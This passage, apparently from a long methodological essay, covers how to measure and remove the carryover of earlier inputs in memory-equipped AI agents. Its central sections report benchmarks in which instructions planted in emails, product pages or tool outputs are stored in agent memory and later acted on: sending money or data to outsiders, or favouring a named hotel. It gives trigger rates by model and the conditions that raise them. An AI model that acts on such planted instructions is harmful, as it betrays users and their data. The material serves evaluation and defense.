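The right-hand column lists all 12 ordered pairs of different letters, once each. This works because the first sequence uses steps of one, two and three around the circle, and each replacement repeats those steps from a new letter. Every input also appears once in each period, so a general change over time affects all four equally. Statisticians call this arrangement a Williams square. An odd number of inputs requires two squares.

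Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* contrasts the same four sequences with a simpler set, ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Both sets use each input once in every period, but in the simpler set B follows A three times and never follows C or D. If the assistant behaved oddly after B, an evaluator could not tell whether B or the preceding A caused it.

In a Williams square, no input follows itself. Repeating the last input of each sequence, as in ABCDD, adds the missing pairs. For two inputs, Penn State gives a set of four longer sequences, ABBA, BAAB, AABB and BBAA. Each of the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB occurs three times, and both inputs appear equally often in every period.

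### Exposures that lie dormant

All these designs balance first-order carryover, the effect of the immediately preceding input. Penn State gives two reasons for usually ignoring the effects of earlier inputs: when first-order carryover is negligible, higher-order carryover usually is too, and designs that balance both are unwieldy. The first reason makes sense for a drug that leaves the body steadily, but is a poor assumption for an agent like OpenClaw, in which a remark's influence can disappear and later return. A database entry about hotels may also go unused through five sessions on other subjects and reach the model in the sixth.

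Older carryover can also bias a design that handles first-order carryover correctly. Penn State shows that with the sequences ABB and BAA, the estimated difference between A and B shifts by a third of the difference between their second-order carryover effects. If A adds 12 points two sessions later and B adds nothing, the estimate of A minus B is 4 points too low.

In the Williams square, only 8 of the 12 ordered pairs occur two sessions apart, and only 4 occur three sessions apart. For example, D never comes two sessions after A, and C never comes two sessions after B. An evaluator who suspects that an exposure can have a delayed effect should therefore directly vary the number of sessions between exposure and probe.

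This is harder than it sounds, because the distance is the probe's position minus the exposure's position. Moving the probe later gives the memory more time to fill up with other material. Moving the exposure earlier means that the agent reads it with a emptier memory. A small grid can separate distance from the position of the exposure:

| Exposure in session | Probe in session | Distance |
|---|---|---|
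| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 7 | 10 | 3 |
| 7 | 16 | 9 |

If carryover is the same in the first and third rows, the age of the memory at exposure probably matters little at that distance. Each row needs its own forked pairs, with the neutral exposure in the same position as the real one. Using only one probe per fork is even more important here, because an earlier probe could reactivate a dormant entry.

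### What to randomise

Even with a balanced set of sequences, the evaluator should assign sequences to copies of the agent at random, unless they can fork the agent and start every sequence from every snapshot. With a Williams square, it also helps to shuffle which document gets which letter each time the square is used. Over many squares, this evens out imbalances in how often one document comes two or more places before another.

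The other tasks in the stream need a random order too. Both branches of a forked pair share one order, and each pair should get a new one. If every pair used the same order, the result might depend on a quirk of that order, such as a hotel booking that always came just before the probe.

The position of the exposure should also vary, because the same memory system can behave differently early and late in a stream. In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested MemCon, a program that learns when an agent should retrieve, merge or delete memories. Over the first 100 tasks of a 400-task stream, the full version succeeded on 46% and a version that could not merge or delete succeeded on 47%. Over the last 100 tasks, the full version succeeded on 64% and the restricted version on 56%, an 8-point advantage that an experiment of only 100 tasks would have missed.

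The order in which evaluators run the branches is easy to overlook, but it can produce differences that look like carryover. If the exposed branch always runs first, a hosted model may change or a website may update its prices before the other branch runs, or the first run may leave behind files that the second finds. The evaluator can flip a coin for each pair to decide which branch runs first, or run both at once on separate machines.

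### When agents share a memory

So far, each copy of the agent has had its own memory. Now suppose 20 colleagues use one assistant with a shared memory, and the evaluator randomly gives ten of them the praise for K and the other ten the neutral guide. The praise enters the shared memory and raises K's share from 10% to 22% for everyone. The two groups have identical results, so the evaluator wrongly concludes there was no carryover.

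The unit of randomisation has to be the whole memory store, along with everyone who uses it. Likewise, all the agents that share a mailbox or project folder belong in the same arm. Ten teams with separate stores would make a small but valid experiment.

The unit also determines the real sample size. Guo and Deng make this point about website experiments that assign treatments to users, where several page views by the same user are not independent. Likewise, an experiment with 500 sessions using one exposed store and 500 using one neutral store compares only two units. If the stores already differed before the experiment, running more sessions would only measure that difference more precisely.

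### Switchbacks for a live system

If an evaluator has only one memory store and cannot copy it, they can run a switchback experiment, which randomises the condition applied in each time period. Ride-hailing companies use switchbacks to test pricing rules because drivers and riders in a city affect one another. The whole city gets one rule for some periods and the other rule for the rest.

Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2023), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, worked out when to switch if a treatment can affect outcomes for at most m further periods. They estimate the difference between using one treatment throughout and using the other throughout, so they use only periods in which the current treatment was also in place for the previous m periods. Switching more often allows more independent coin flips but leaves fewer of these periods, so the design has to balance the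 two. For 12 periods and m = 2, their optimal design flips a fair coin at the start of periods 1, 5, 7 and 9.

For a live assistant, a period could be a day, with one document in the team's inbox each morning and the same hotel request each evening. The difference between using A every day and using B every day would combine the immediate effect with carryover. To isolate carryover, the evaluator needs to compare B days that follow an A day with B days that follow another B day. This is the AB and BB comparison from Balaam's design, made within one system over time. The evening requests are also inputs, and the evaluator cannot discard them in a live assistant.

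Twelve days would not be enough, because four coin flips have only 16 possible outcomes, so a test based on the randomisation cannot give a p-value below 1/16, or about 6%. The assumption that m is limited is a bigger problem. If praise from day 1 stays in memory permanently, it affects every later day regardless of the coin flips, and the gap between A days and B days shrinks towards zero.

One remedy is to delete the entry between blocks, if the evaluator can show that the deletion worked. Another is to use several separate systems that all start with B and switch to A on different, randomly chosen days, without ever switching back. Each day, the systems that have not yet switched serve as the comparison for those that have. This design works even if the effects are permanent.

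### How much task order changes results

Several studies from 2026 measured how the order of ordinary tasks affects agents with memory. None planted an exposure, but they show how much an evaluator risks by using a single order.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the largest effects of input order in *RoutePrism*. They built each memory twice from the same records, in the original order and in reverse, without changing the text or dates. They chose questions whose correct answer did not depend on the order. One memory system grouped similar records and kept only the last to arrive in each group. For a user with four records about money, it kept a record of later financial activities when the records arrived in the original order. When they arrived in reverse, it kept the user's account of enjoying making a budget, which the question was about.

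Across 63 questions from 29 users, an average of 5.7% of the records found in either memory were in both. Xu and colleagues also drew repeated answers from each memory to measure the noise floor. Answers from different orders disagreed 53 percentage points more often than repeated answers from the same order, and accuracy was 44 percentage points higher when the inputs were in reverse order.

A second system kept only the last three records. Its answers also disagreed more often between different orders than within the same order, by 49 points, but accuracy rose by only 2.8 points (95% interval −18 to 24). Gains on some questions offset losses on others, much as they did in the robot experiments.

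To check that the lost records mattered, Xu and colleagues took 33 questions for which the first system had lost exactly one useful record. Accuracy was 21% without the record, 88% when they put it back, and 28% when they put an irrelevant record in the same place.

These numbers are probably much larger than most agents would show. Each user had only four to seven records, and the researchers designed the first system to expose this kind of failure. Reversing the list is also an extreme change. Swapping its two halves altered the stored records for all 63 questions but changed accuracy by only about 1 point. With A-MEM, a system of linked notes, changing the order altered internal labels but not the text that reached the model.

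Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate with Memory*, found smaller effects in a different setting. They gave a memory to a small model that predicts the next step of an agent's task so that software can prepare for that step. They ran the same tasks in the default order, shuffled, and grouped by type. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, accuracy with full memory was 40.0% in the default order, 42.4% shuffled and 38.0% grouped. Without memory, it stayed between 15.5% and 16.3%.

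The version without memory makes this comparison much more convincing because it shows how much scores vary when nothing can carry over. Order does not always matter: on a set of web-browsing tasks, scores with full memory varied by only 0.3 points. But in two other task sets, the order changed which memory system scored best. Li and colleagues suggest that grouping similar tasks makes the early memory less diverse, but they did not test this explanation. The study also measures predictions about an agent, using fixed recordings of the agent's behaviour.

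Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Prologue*, shuffled a stream of programming tasks into five orders and tested the final memory from each on the same held-out problems. Results varied noticeably between orders for two existing memory methods, and less for Janus, a controller that rejects some memory updates after comparing the old and new memories on a small set of tasks. Some of this variation may be noise, because the paper reports no repeated runs of the same order and its standard settings include random sampling.

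*Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that suggests how the order of inputs could harm an agent's performance. The agent kept at most 20 rules from past tasks and worked through 873 engineering questions that tended to come in blocks by subject. The researchers repeatedly tested it on a question about a steam pipe. It answered correctly at four of the first five checkpoints, while its memory still held between one and six rules about heat. Later blocks on electrical engineering pushed those rules out, and the agent then answered incorrectly at all four remaining checkpoints. This fits the idea that newer rules displaced useful older ones, but the evidence comes from a single question, and there was no run with the subjects mixed.

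The paper's evaluation framework, SeqMem-Eval, used one fixed order for each dataset. Dong and colleagues explain that every new order means repeating the whole process, including all the memory updates and the tests at intermediate checkpoints. Each repeat can take many tokens, since one of their memory methods used about 36 times as many as the agent without memory. They note that their results apply to the orders they used.

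However, repeating a single order is a poor way to save money. In a supplementary test of MemCon on ALFWorld, Jiang and colleagues varied both the task order and the model's random sampling over five runs. They report a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points from order and 1.1 from sampling. Five runs give only rough estimates, but if the figures are about right, the average of ten runs in one order would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. Using a different order for each of the ten runs would reduce it to about 0.7.

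## Whether an earlier input's influence fades over later sessions

A trialist can plan a washout in advance because most drugs have a constant half-life, the time the body takes to eliminate half of what remains. ICH's *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024), an international guideline for comparing versions of the same drug, recommends a washout of at least five half-lives. Trialists can then check the washout by measuring the drug in each volunteer's blood just before the next dose. If the level is above 5% of that volunteer's peak for the period, they leave the period out of the main analysis. Four half-lives would leave 6.25% of the drug, slightly too much to pass this check, while five would leave 3.125%.

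The rule works because the body removes the same fraction of the drug in every half-life, whatever the patient does. It does not cover changes that outlast the drug. *Disadvantages*, another page of Penn State's course on crossover designs, gives the examples of permanent liver damage, which alters how a patient processes later drugs, and what people learn from taking an educational test.

An agent's memory has no comparable rate of loss. *Continuum Memory Architectures for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual retrieval store as static storage whose "items never decay". Some products do have date rules. OpenClaw, for example, loads only two days of daily notes at startup. Without such a rule, an agent that sits idle for a month has the same memory afterward as before, so if an influence fades, something in the later sessions must have weakened it.

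Two benchmarks, published in October and November 2026, tracked planted instructions across many sessions. One repeated the same request with no other work in between, and the other gave the agent ordinary tasks.

### Five rounds of the same request

*After the Attacker Leaves*, by Xu and colleagues, introduces CarryoverBench, a benchmark of 101 attack tasks in 12 areas of everyday work, such as shopping, email and travel booking. In 35 of them, the planted instruction can only take effect in the session where the agent reads it. The other 66 test carryover, 30 through the task file that the agent opens when a timer wakes it and 36 through the memory file that loads with every request. The agent reads the instruction once, in material such as an email or a product page. Five follow-up rounds come next, each with a fresh agent and the files left by the first session.

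For the instruction to work, the agent must store it and later act on it. The storage rate is the share of exposures that leave identifiable content in memory. The conditional trigger rate is the share of stored exposures that change behaviour in a given later session. The overall success rate is their product:

P(acts) = P(stores) × P(acts | stored)

Qwen3-235B, for example, stored 28 of 30 instructions in the task file (93%). In the first round it acted on 23 of those 28 (82%), or 77% of all 30 tasks. The exposure happens only once, so any fading has to appear in the conditional trigger rate, which is the share of stored instructions that the model acts on.

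Xu and colleagues report the results of each round as percentages of all tasks. Converted back to counts, they are:

| Model | Stored in task file, of 30 | Acted on in rounds 1 to 5 | Stored in memory file, of 36 | Acted on in rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 8 | 6, 8, 6, 8, 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17, 16, 15, 15, 15 | 17 | 11, 11, 11, 12, 13 |
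| GLM-5 | 12 | 11, 11, 11, 11, 10 | 9 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 23, 23, 23, 23, 21 | 24 | 16, 17, 17, 14, 15 |
| All five | 62 | 55, 54, 53, 52, 50 | 61 | 40, 43, 41, 41, 41 |

The models differed most in how often they stored the instruction. Once it was in the task file, they nearly always acted on it. When it was in the memory file, they acted on it about two thirds of the time overall, and GLM-5 did so less than half the time.

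Xu and colleagues conclude that the trigger rates show no steady decline. The memory file results fit this well, with 40 successes in the first round and 41 in the last. The task file results fit less well, because the combined count falls slightly in every round, from 55 to 50. That drop of five in 62 may be chance, and the count certainly did not come close to halving. Some of the rates that stay flat also rest on very few cases, because GPT-5.4 stored only one instruction in the task file and three in the memory file.

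The bigger problem is that the experiment gave the instructions little opportunity to fade. Each memory-file round repeated the same follow-up request, and each task-file round consisted only of the timer's fixed prompt. The agent did no other work between rounds, and the models ran at temperature 0. Xu and colleagues call each round "an effectively identical input". Five such rounds are close to replicates, so they are more useful for estimating the noise floor than for measuring fading.

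The agent software also raised the conditional trigger rate. It loads the memory file under an instruction to apply saved preferences automatically, without asking for confirmation. The timer's prompt also includes an instruction to carry out each scheduled task exactly as written. An agent with more cautious standing instructions might act on fewer of the stored ones.

### When the later request changes

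A further experiment in the same paper shows how much the result depends on the follow-up request. After GLM-5 or Qwen3 had stored an instruction in the memory file, Xu and colleagues restored the other files to their clean versions, made four copies of the workspace and gave each copy a different request. The two models had stored 34 instructions between them:

| Later request | Stored instructions acted on, of 34 |
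|---|---|
| Exact repeat of the original request | 20 |
| Original request in other words | 20 |
| Different request in the same area of work | 0 |
| Unrelated request | 0 |

A user who made varied requests would therefore see the influence disappear on most days and return whenever the original kind of task came up, even though the stored text stayed the same. Xu and colleagues warn against attributing this entirely to topic, because some of the later requests gave the agent no occasion to follow the instruction, as when an instruction concerns payments and the task doesn't involve one.

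The same team found a decline when they moved the memory-file tasks to another agent program, Hermes. Qwen3 acted on 8 of 12 stored instructions in the first round, 3 in the second, and 3 or 4 in each later round. The notes in memory had not changed, but the agent had found its replies and sent files from earlier rounds and concluded that the work was done. Repeatedly probing the same copy caused this decline, which would look like fading on a graph. Running each probe on a separate fork prevents it.

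Agents could also weaken an influence by cleaning up their own memory. In one variant, Xu and colleagues told three of the models that they could review, edit or remove entries in both files. The agents did not change or remove any entries over five rounds. However, the researchers also told the models in the same notice that the files' contents "should be followed", so this result is weak evidence about what an agent would do if asked only to look for suspicious entries.

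### Ordinary work in between

In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues tracked planted instructions for much longer. The benchmark has 155 trajectories, each a series of 3 to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking or workplace chat. Each task takes one session. Normally, the planted instruction appears once, at the end of a tool's output in the first session. The agent then does the remaining tasks, and its memory system saves new material after each one.

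Yang and colleagues measured three stages:

- Storage is the share of runs in which memory holds the instruction after the exposure session, whether word for word, reworded or in part. A language model makes this judgement.
- Retrieval is the share of later sessions in which the memory system returns at least one item containing it.
- Later behaviour is the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the instruction asked.

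The share of later tasks in which an agent follows the earlier instruction is a better measure of fading than the share of runs in which it does so at least once. The share of runs is much higher because a long run offers many chances. With the memory system Memora, agents followed the instruction in 8% of later tasks but at least once in 60% of runs.

To find out how the instruction reached later sessions, Yang and colleagues separated persistence from propagation. Persistence means that the agent retrieves an entry from the exposure session itself. Propagation means that it retrieves the instruction from an entry created or rewritten in a later session. For example, if the hotel assistant reads praise for chain K, books K a week later and saves a note about the booking, that note may preserve the recommendation even if the agent never retrieves the original entry again.

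Propagation was common. With A-MEM, the system of linked notes, and a simple wording of the instruction, 60% of the sessions that retrieved the instruction got it only from original entries, 8% only from newer ones, and 32% from both. After Yang and colleagues refined the wording to suit the memory system, the shares were 37%, 13% and 50%. They had also kept retrieved text out of the records that each memory system saved, so the instruction could not spread just because the software copied its own output back into memory. A product without that precaution might show more propagation.

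A half-life is also a poor model because an instruction, unlike a drug, can make more of itself. If it leads the agent to write new notes, it can become easier to retrieve over time. Those notes also complicate deletion, since deleting the original entry leaves them in place.

### Results by distance and by earlier history

The best evidence on distance comes from 31 trajectories that mix all four areas of work. Yang and colleagues divided the later sessions into four groups by their distance from the exposure. The share of tasks in which the agent followed the instruction was lower at a distance of 31 or more sessions than in the first ten for four of the five memory systems. For the fifth, Letta, it stayed at around 15% in all four groups. Letta also kept retrieving the instruction in more than half of the sessions. It has a small core memory that the agent sees with every request, and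 Yang and colleagues think this explains why the share stayed steady.

These curves are less certain at long distances than at short ones. Only 6 of the 31 trajectories are long enough to reach a distance of 31, so the last group contains a different set of trajectories from the first. The tasks also differ, because no task appears twice in a trajectory. Agents followed the instruction far more often in the area of work it was aimed at. With Letta, they followed it in 38% of those tasks and 6% of the others. If the long trajectories had fewer such tasks towards the end, the curve would fall even if memory worked as well as before. Measuring the same six trajectories from start to finish, with the same probe at each distance, would remove both sources of uncertainty.

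Yang and colleagues then repeated these 31 trajectories with agents that already had a past. Before the first task, they filled each memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation:

| Memory system | Storage, empty start → with history | Retrieval in later sessions | Instruction followed in later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97% → 98% | 70% → 38% | 8.2% → 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 97% → 100% | 13% → 5% | 2.7% → 1.5% |
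| Letta | 97% → 96% | 56% → 8% | 14.3% → 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 49% → 48% | 38% → 19% | 6.4% → 2.6% |
| Memora | 98% → 97% | 74% → 44% | 8.4% → 5.3% |

Letta showed the strongest carryover of the five when it started with an empty memory, and none when it started with a history. An evaluator who tested only one of these conditions would have concluded that the influence was persistent in the first case or that the system was safe in the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that the earlier conversations affected what Letta promoted to its core memory and how it summarised new material. The planted instruction may have been stored in an empty core memory but not in one already in use.

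In a separate test that supports this, Yang and colleagues moved the exposure from the first session to the middle of trajectories with a single area of work. The share of later tasks in which the agent followed the instruction fell from 46% to 7% with Letta, but rose from 21% to 25% with Mem0. Letta's drop was probably due to what was already in memory. It cannot be explained by the number of sessions since the exposure, because a later exposure leaves fewer sessions in which the influence can fade.

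### The missing unexposed runs

In both benchmarks, the researchers also ran agents without the planted instruction, but they report only how well those agents did their work, not how often their behaviour would have counted as following the instruction. The studies therefore measure how often exposed agents behave as instructed, which equals the rate of carryover only if unexposed agents never behave that way.

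This assumption is safe for most of the tasks. An agent has no reason to send money to a particular foreign account or data to an outsider's address if it has never seen that account or address. The assumption is less obviously safe for one of MemoryDojo's goals, getting the agent to recommend a named hotel, because an assistant might recommend that hotel anyway, as with chain K.

The Letta runs that started with a history happen to provide a partial check on the baseline. They used the same tasks and goals as the runs from an empty start, and the agent met none of the goals in roughly 2,600 later tasks. If unexposed agents often recommended the hotel on their own, some of these agents should have done so too. The baseline in Yang and colleagues' other runs is therefore probably close to zero. An evaluation can't rely on this kind of coincidence, so it still needs a neutral branch, especially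 when the outcome is an ordinary choice such as which hotel to book.

### What makes an influence fade

Competition in retrieval explains much of the fall in the table above. When memory already held 50 sessions, storage hardly changed, but every system retrieved the planted instruction less often. With A-MEM and Memora, the agent followed a retrieved instruction about 12% of the time with or without those earlier sessions, so almost all of the decline came from less frequent retrieval. A-MEM returns only five notes per request, so the planted note must rank in the top five to be retrieved.

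*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) isolates the effect of memory size by changing only the number of ordinary entries. With five entries retrieved per request, raising that number from 100 to 3,000 did not change how often agents stored the planted item. Retrieval of the item fell from 99% to 77% in the worst case, and the attack still worked 59% to 69% of the time with 3,000 entries. The researchers started with a fuller memory, so retrieval fell without any time having to pass.

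The effect of rewriting is harder to predict. After the long history, Letta still retrieved some version of the instruction in about 200 later tasks, but the agent followed it in none of them, compared with 26% when its memory started empty. This may be because summarising had removed the part that told the agent what to do. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) joined conversations into increasingly long sessions and gave them to two systems that rewrite each session into memory entries. The systems kept less as sessions grew, but the accuracy of their answers rose at some lengths and fell at others. Whether a sentence survives can therefore depend on how much else was in the same session.

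A memory that loses old content gradually may not have a single half-life. *RPMem* (2026) measured how much of each session's contribution remained in a fixed-size memory where every update blends new material with old. After one update, sessions that opened a new subject kept 1.31 times as much of their contribution as sessions that only added detail. After 60 updates, they kept 6.64 times as much. If each kind had lost a constant fraction per update, the ratio after 60 updates would have been 1.31⁶⁰, or about 11 million. Recall accuracy barely fell, from 86.7% right after the relevant session to 86.5% after the sessions that followed.

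Eviction removes content outright. For example, the agent that could keep only 20 rules lost its rules about heat during a block of electrical engineering. Claude Code loads only a limited amount of its memory index at startup, which has a similar effect, though the lines it leaves out stay on disk.

In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) ran up to 100 unrelated sessions after an agent had stored a harmful goal. In five of the eight cases with a growing memory, the effect stayed near its maximum. In the other three, it faded because the agent rejected the note in later sessions or new notes buried it.

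Elapsed time does not directly affect any of these processes, so describing a washout as "30 days" gives almost no information about an agent unless its software has rules about dates. A description such as "80 sessions of office work, which added 400 entries" is far more informative. The kind of work also matters, because entries about hotels compete with the praise for K in a way that entries about spreadsheets do not.

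### Plotting carryover against distance

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has one later test, so it measures influence at only one point in time. To measure how influence changes over later sessions, the evaluator can run a long series of ordinary tasks in both branches of each forked pair and save snapshots of each branch along the way, for example just before sessions 1, 10, 40 and 80 after the exposure. The evaluator then runs the probe on a separate fork of each snapshot.

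Every pair then contributes to every point, so the early and late parts of the curve come from the same runs. Spacing the probes further apart at later sessions covers a long range with few probes. The graph plots the difference between the branches against the number of sessions, with a confidence interval at each point. A second axis could show how many entries memory holds by each session.

It also helps to plot storage and retrieval alongside behaviour. In this invented example, 80% of the exposed hotel assistants store the praise and still have it at every distance:

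| Sessions since exposure | Praise retrieved | K picked after praise | K picked after neutral guide | Carryover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 22% | 10% | 12 points |
| 10 | 80% | 24% | 12% | 12 points |
| 40 | 40% | 22% | 16% | 6 points |
| 80 | 0% | 16% | 16% | 0 points |

The exposed branch alone looks stable up to session 40, because K becomes more popular for other reasons. Comparing it with the neutral branch shows that carryover has halved by then. By session 80 carryover is zero on this probe, but the praise is still in storage, and a request that matches it more closely could bring the carryover back. A second curve for such a request would show whether the influence is gone or can still be triggered.

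A flat stretch can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose memory returns the five best matches for the probe, and each other entry has a 0.5% chance of matching better than the praise. The praise drops out once five entries beat it:

| Other entries in memory | Average number that match better | Chance that the praise is retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 99.6% |
| 400 | 2 | 95% |
| 600 | 3 | 82% |
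| 1,000 | 5 | 44% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 3% |

If memory starts empty and the agent adds ten entries per session, the chance of retrieving the earlier input hardly changes over the first 40 sessions, but it is down to half by session 93 and almost zero by session 200. An evaluator who fitted a half-life to the small drop between sessions 20 and 40 would get about 275 sessions.

A loading limit causes a more abrupt drop. If the praise is on line 150 of an index that loads 200 lines, and each session adds five lines above it, the praise loads for ten more sessions and is missing from the eleventh. An evaluator could not predict this from measurements of the first ten. The evaluator can find such limits in the product's documentation or settings and choose distances on both sides of them. If the limits are unknown, a flat curve supports at most a claim such as "no decline over 40 sessions and 400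 new entries".

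## Resetting an agent and checking that the reset worked

When an influence does not fade on its own, the evaluator has to remove it. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets a useful standard: after the reset, the agent should behave like a twin that never received the input. A reset can fail by leaving part of the influence in place or by removing harmless memories that the twin would still have.

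### Five kinds of reset

| Reset | What it removes | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | Text in the context window | Memory, files, scheduled tasks and everything outside the agent |
| Deleting the entry | The entry that records the exposure | Summaries and facts derived from it, other stores, the current conversation |
| Clearing the store | Every entry in that store | Other stores, cached results, project files, scheduled tasks |
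| Rebuilding memory from clean records | The exposure and everything derived from it, if the records really are clean | Traces in records that the evaluator missed, and anything outside memory |
| Restoring a full snapshot | Every change to the saved state since the snapshot | Sent messages, bookings and other changes to outside services, and any state the snapshot left out |

A new conversation is the weakest reset because, as Xu and colleagues point out, it clears only the chat history.

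Deleting a memory entry, conversely, does not affect a conversation already under way. Yao and colleagues gave agents facts such as a home address, let them use each fact, and then deleted the stored record without ending the session. Across three sets of tasks, the agents still leaked the fact in 86% to 100% of episodes, the same rates as without deletion. The fact remained in the session's summaries and plans, and in the cache where the server keeps its calculations on earlier text. When the researchers removed only the fact from that cache, the agents still leaked it in 13% to 93% of episodes, because the model had processed the surrounding text with the fact present.

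An evaluator who deletes an entry should therefore also start a new conversation. Even then, copies of the content may remain elsewhere in memory.

### What survives when an entry is deleted

Suppose a user tells an assistant her new door code. That evening the memory system writes the code into a summary of the day and a separate note, and a week later it builds a profile from the summary. Deleting the original message leaves the code in all three. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 35 such secrets in long conversations and had a small language model write the memory. The model copied 14 of them exactly into derived entries. A larger model, tested on more conversations, did so for 60 of 71.

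Finding all the derived entries is difficult. In the run with the small model, a message could have influenced 58 of the 967 derived entries on average, counting every entry whose writer had the message in view, directly or through an earlier summary. The researchers also tried a narrower rule, which counted only the three most similar items as an entry's sources. With the larger model, this rule left the topics of 13 of the 71 secrets in readable entries.

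Some copies of deleted memories matter less for carryover than for privacy. Ameur and colleagues deleted three memories containing secrets from mem0, an open-source memory system. No live entry mentioned the secrets afterwards, but all three were still in mem0's files, partly because mem0 writes the text of each deleted memory into a history table. A thief could read that table, but its contents can affect the agent's behaviour only if software feeds them back to the model or someone restores them from a backup.

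Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent uses a surviving copy of a deleted record in *AfterDeleteBench*. They stored a secret, built a summary that repeated it word for word, and deleted only the original record. One direct question then recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases, and never from matched agents that had not received it. In a second experiment, memory held each secret only as three parts in separate records. Three models, given a rule for joining the parts, reconstructed 62% to 99% of the secrets.

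Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, a study from the software company Workday, compared deletion methods step by step. They hid random codes in past conversations, deleted them, and tried to extract them from the agent. They asked for the code directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, and posed as a developer who needed a debugging report. The table gives the share of codes that Gemma 3, one of their two models, still reproduced:

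| Deletion step | Memory stores full messages | Memory stores key facts | Memory stores one-sentence summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 21% | 19% |
| Remove the code from the original messages | 0% | 21% | 19% |
| Also rewrite the affected summaries from the cleaned messages | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Remove the code from every copy and drop empty entries | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the code in every copy with a redaction marker | 0% | 0% | 0% |

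When memory held key facts or summaries, cleaning the original messages had no effect because about a fifth of the codes had already passed into the derived text and stayed there. GPT-4o-mini gave a similar result with key facts, with recovery at 20% before cleaning and 22% after. Every method that also changed the derived text reduced recovery to zero.

Those zeros are weaker evidence than they look. The deletion test used only 50 conversation histories, so finding no leaks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The study reports intervals of 0% to 0%, but it calculates them by resampling the observed results, which always gives that interval when every result is zero. The researchers also counted only exact copies of the code. This would miss a summary that turned the praise for chain K into "the user likes K", which could still influence the next booking. They did not test whether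 old embeddings or cached text could bring a code back.

### Asking the agent to forget

Ordinary users often cannot edit an agent's memory, so they ask the agent to do it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems on 135 such requests in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* No system fully satisfied more than 1.5% of them. This measure is strict because the system had to pass every question about the request, including attempts to trick it into revealing the information, and keep several unrelated memories. But even on direct questions, the best system forgot as asked only 41% of the time.

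The simplest system had no way to delete anything and stored the request to forget as one more entry. Another erased more than it was asked to, including the user's street address. Some memory systems gradually lower the ranking of old entries instead of erasing them. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that the right query can still retrieve those entries.

An evaluator should not rely on an agent's claim that it has deleted something. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) judged repair by comparing the stored memory before and after the attempt, and ignored the agent's claims and delete commands. Agents had to remove malicious content while keeping every harmless memory on a specified list. They succeeded in 56.1% of the cases in which the malicious content had entered memory.

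### Clearing, rebuilding and restoring

Clearing the store removes derived entries along with the original, so the evaluator does not have to find them. But other stores keep their contents. If the assistant has put "book K for the Berlin trip" in its task file, the instruction is still there when the timer next wakes the agent. Evaluation software that saves model responses to reduce costs can return an answer from before the reset. One store can also undo the cleaning of another. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that five of six models retrained to forget certain answers scored better on those answers when they had access to persistent memory.

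A cleared agent also differs from the twin that never saw the exposure, because the twin still has its other memories. Rebuilding restores most of those memories. The evaluator removes the exposure from the records, deletes everything that could derive from it, and has the memory system process the remaining records again. Ameur and colleagues removed a random 1% of messages and every entry those messages could have influenced. This erased 73% of the derived entries, and the agent's score on questions about the surviving messages fell from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the summaries of 169 sessions took 19 minutes and brought the score back to 27.9.

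When an agent wrote memory entries from four messages at a time, removing 1% of messages erased only 3.8% of entries. An agent that writes its memory from small batches of messages is therefore much easier to clean.

Rebuilding an agent from its records can restore information that the reset was meant to remove. In another experiment by Yao and colleagues, an agent chose between two similar providers after the user had withdrawn a preference that excluded one of them. Agents that had never seen the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. Agents rebuilt from a transcript in which the researchers had blanked out the exact wording of the preference avoided it every time, without ever mentioning the reason, because the transcript still contained the model's own paraphrases of the preference. Blanking out the provider's name as well reduced this to 35%, but an evaluator will not always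 know which words to remove.

Restoring a snapshot from before the exposure resets an agent without guesswork. Yao and colleagues went back to the point just before the fact arrived and replayed the later inputs without it. With the same random seeds, all 450 replies matched those of an agent that had never seen the fact, token for token. They note that replay cannot undo actions that have already affected the outside world, or work out how a person would have replied to a different agent. For example, a hotel booking stays on the hotel's system, and the confirmation may arrive in the inbox after the restore. The evaluator can prevent this by using a simulated mailbox and booking site and restoring them along with the agent. Any update to the model's weights has to be reversed separately.

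### A reset that failed unnoticed

Son, Han and colleagues (2026), a team led by researchers at UCLA, found that their own evidence for the benefits of memory came from faulty experiments. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* describes their system, which divides a long question among several cooperating agents. A persistent store keeps a trace of the reasoning on each question, and the agents can retrieve it when a similar question arrives. To measure the benefit, the team compared runs with this memory switched on and off.

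One evaluation ran the same test questions many times without clearing the system's stored traces, so a repeated question could retrieve the system's earlier work on it. In one run of 100 questions, all 100 already had a stored trace. The store held 48,915 traces from only 2,856 different questions.

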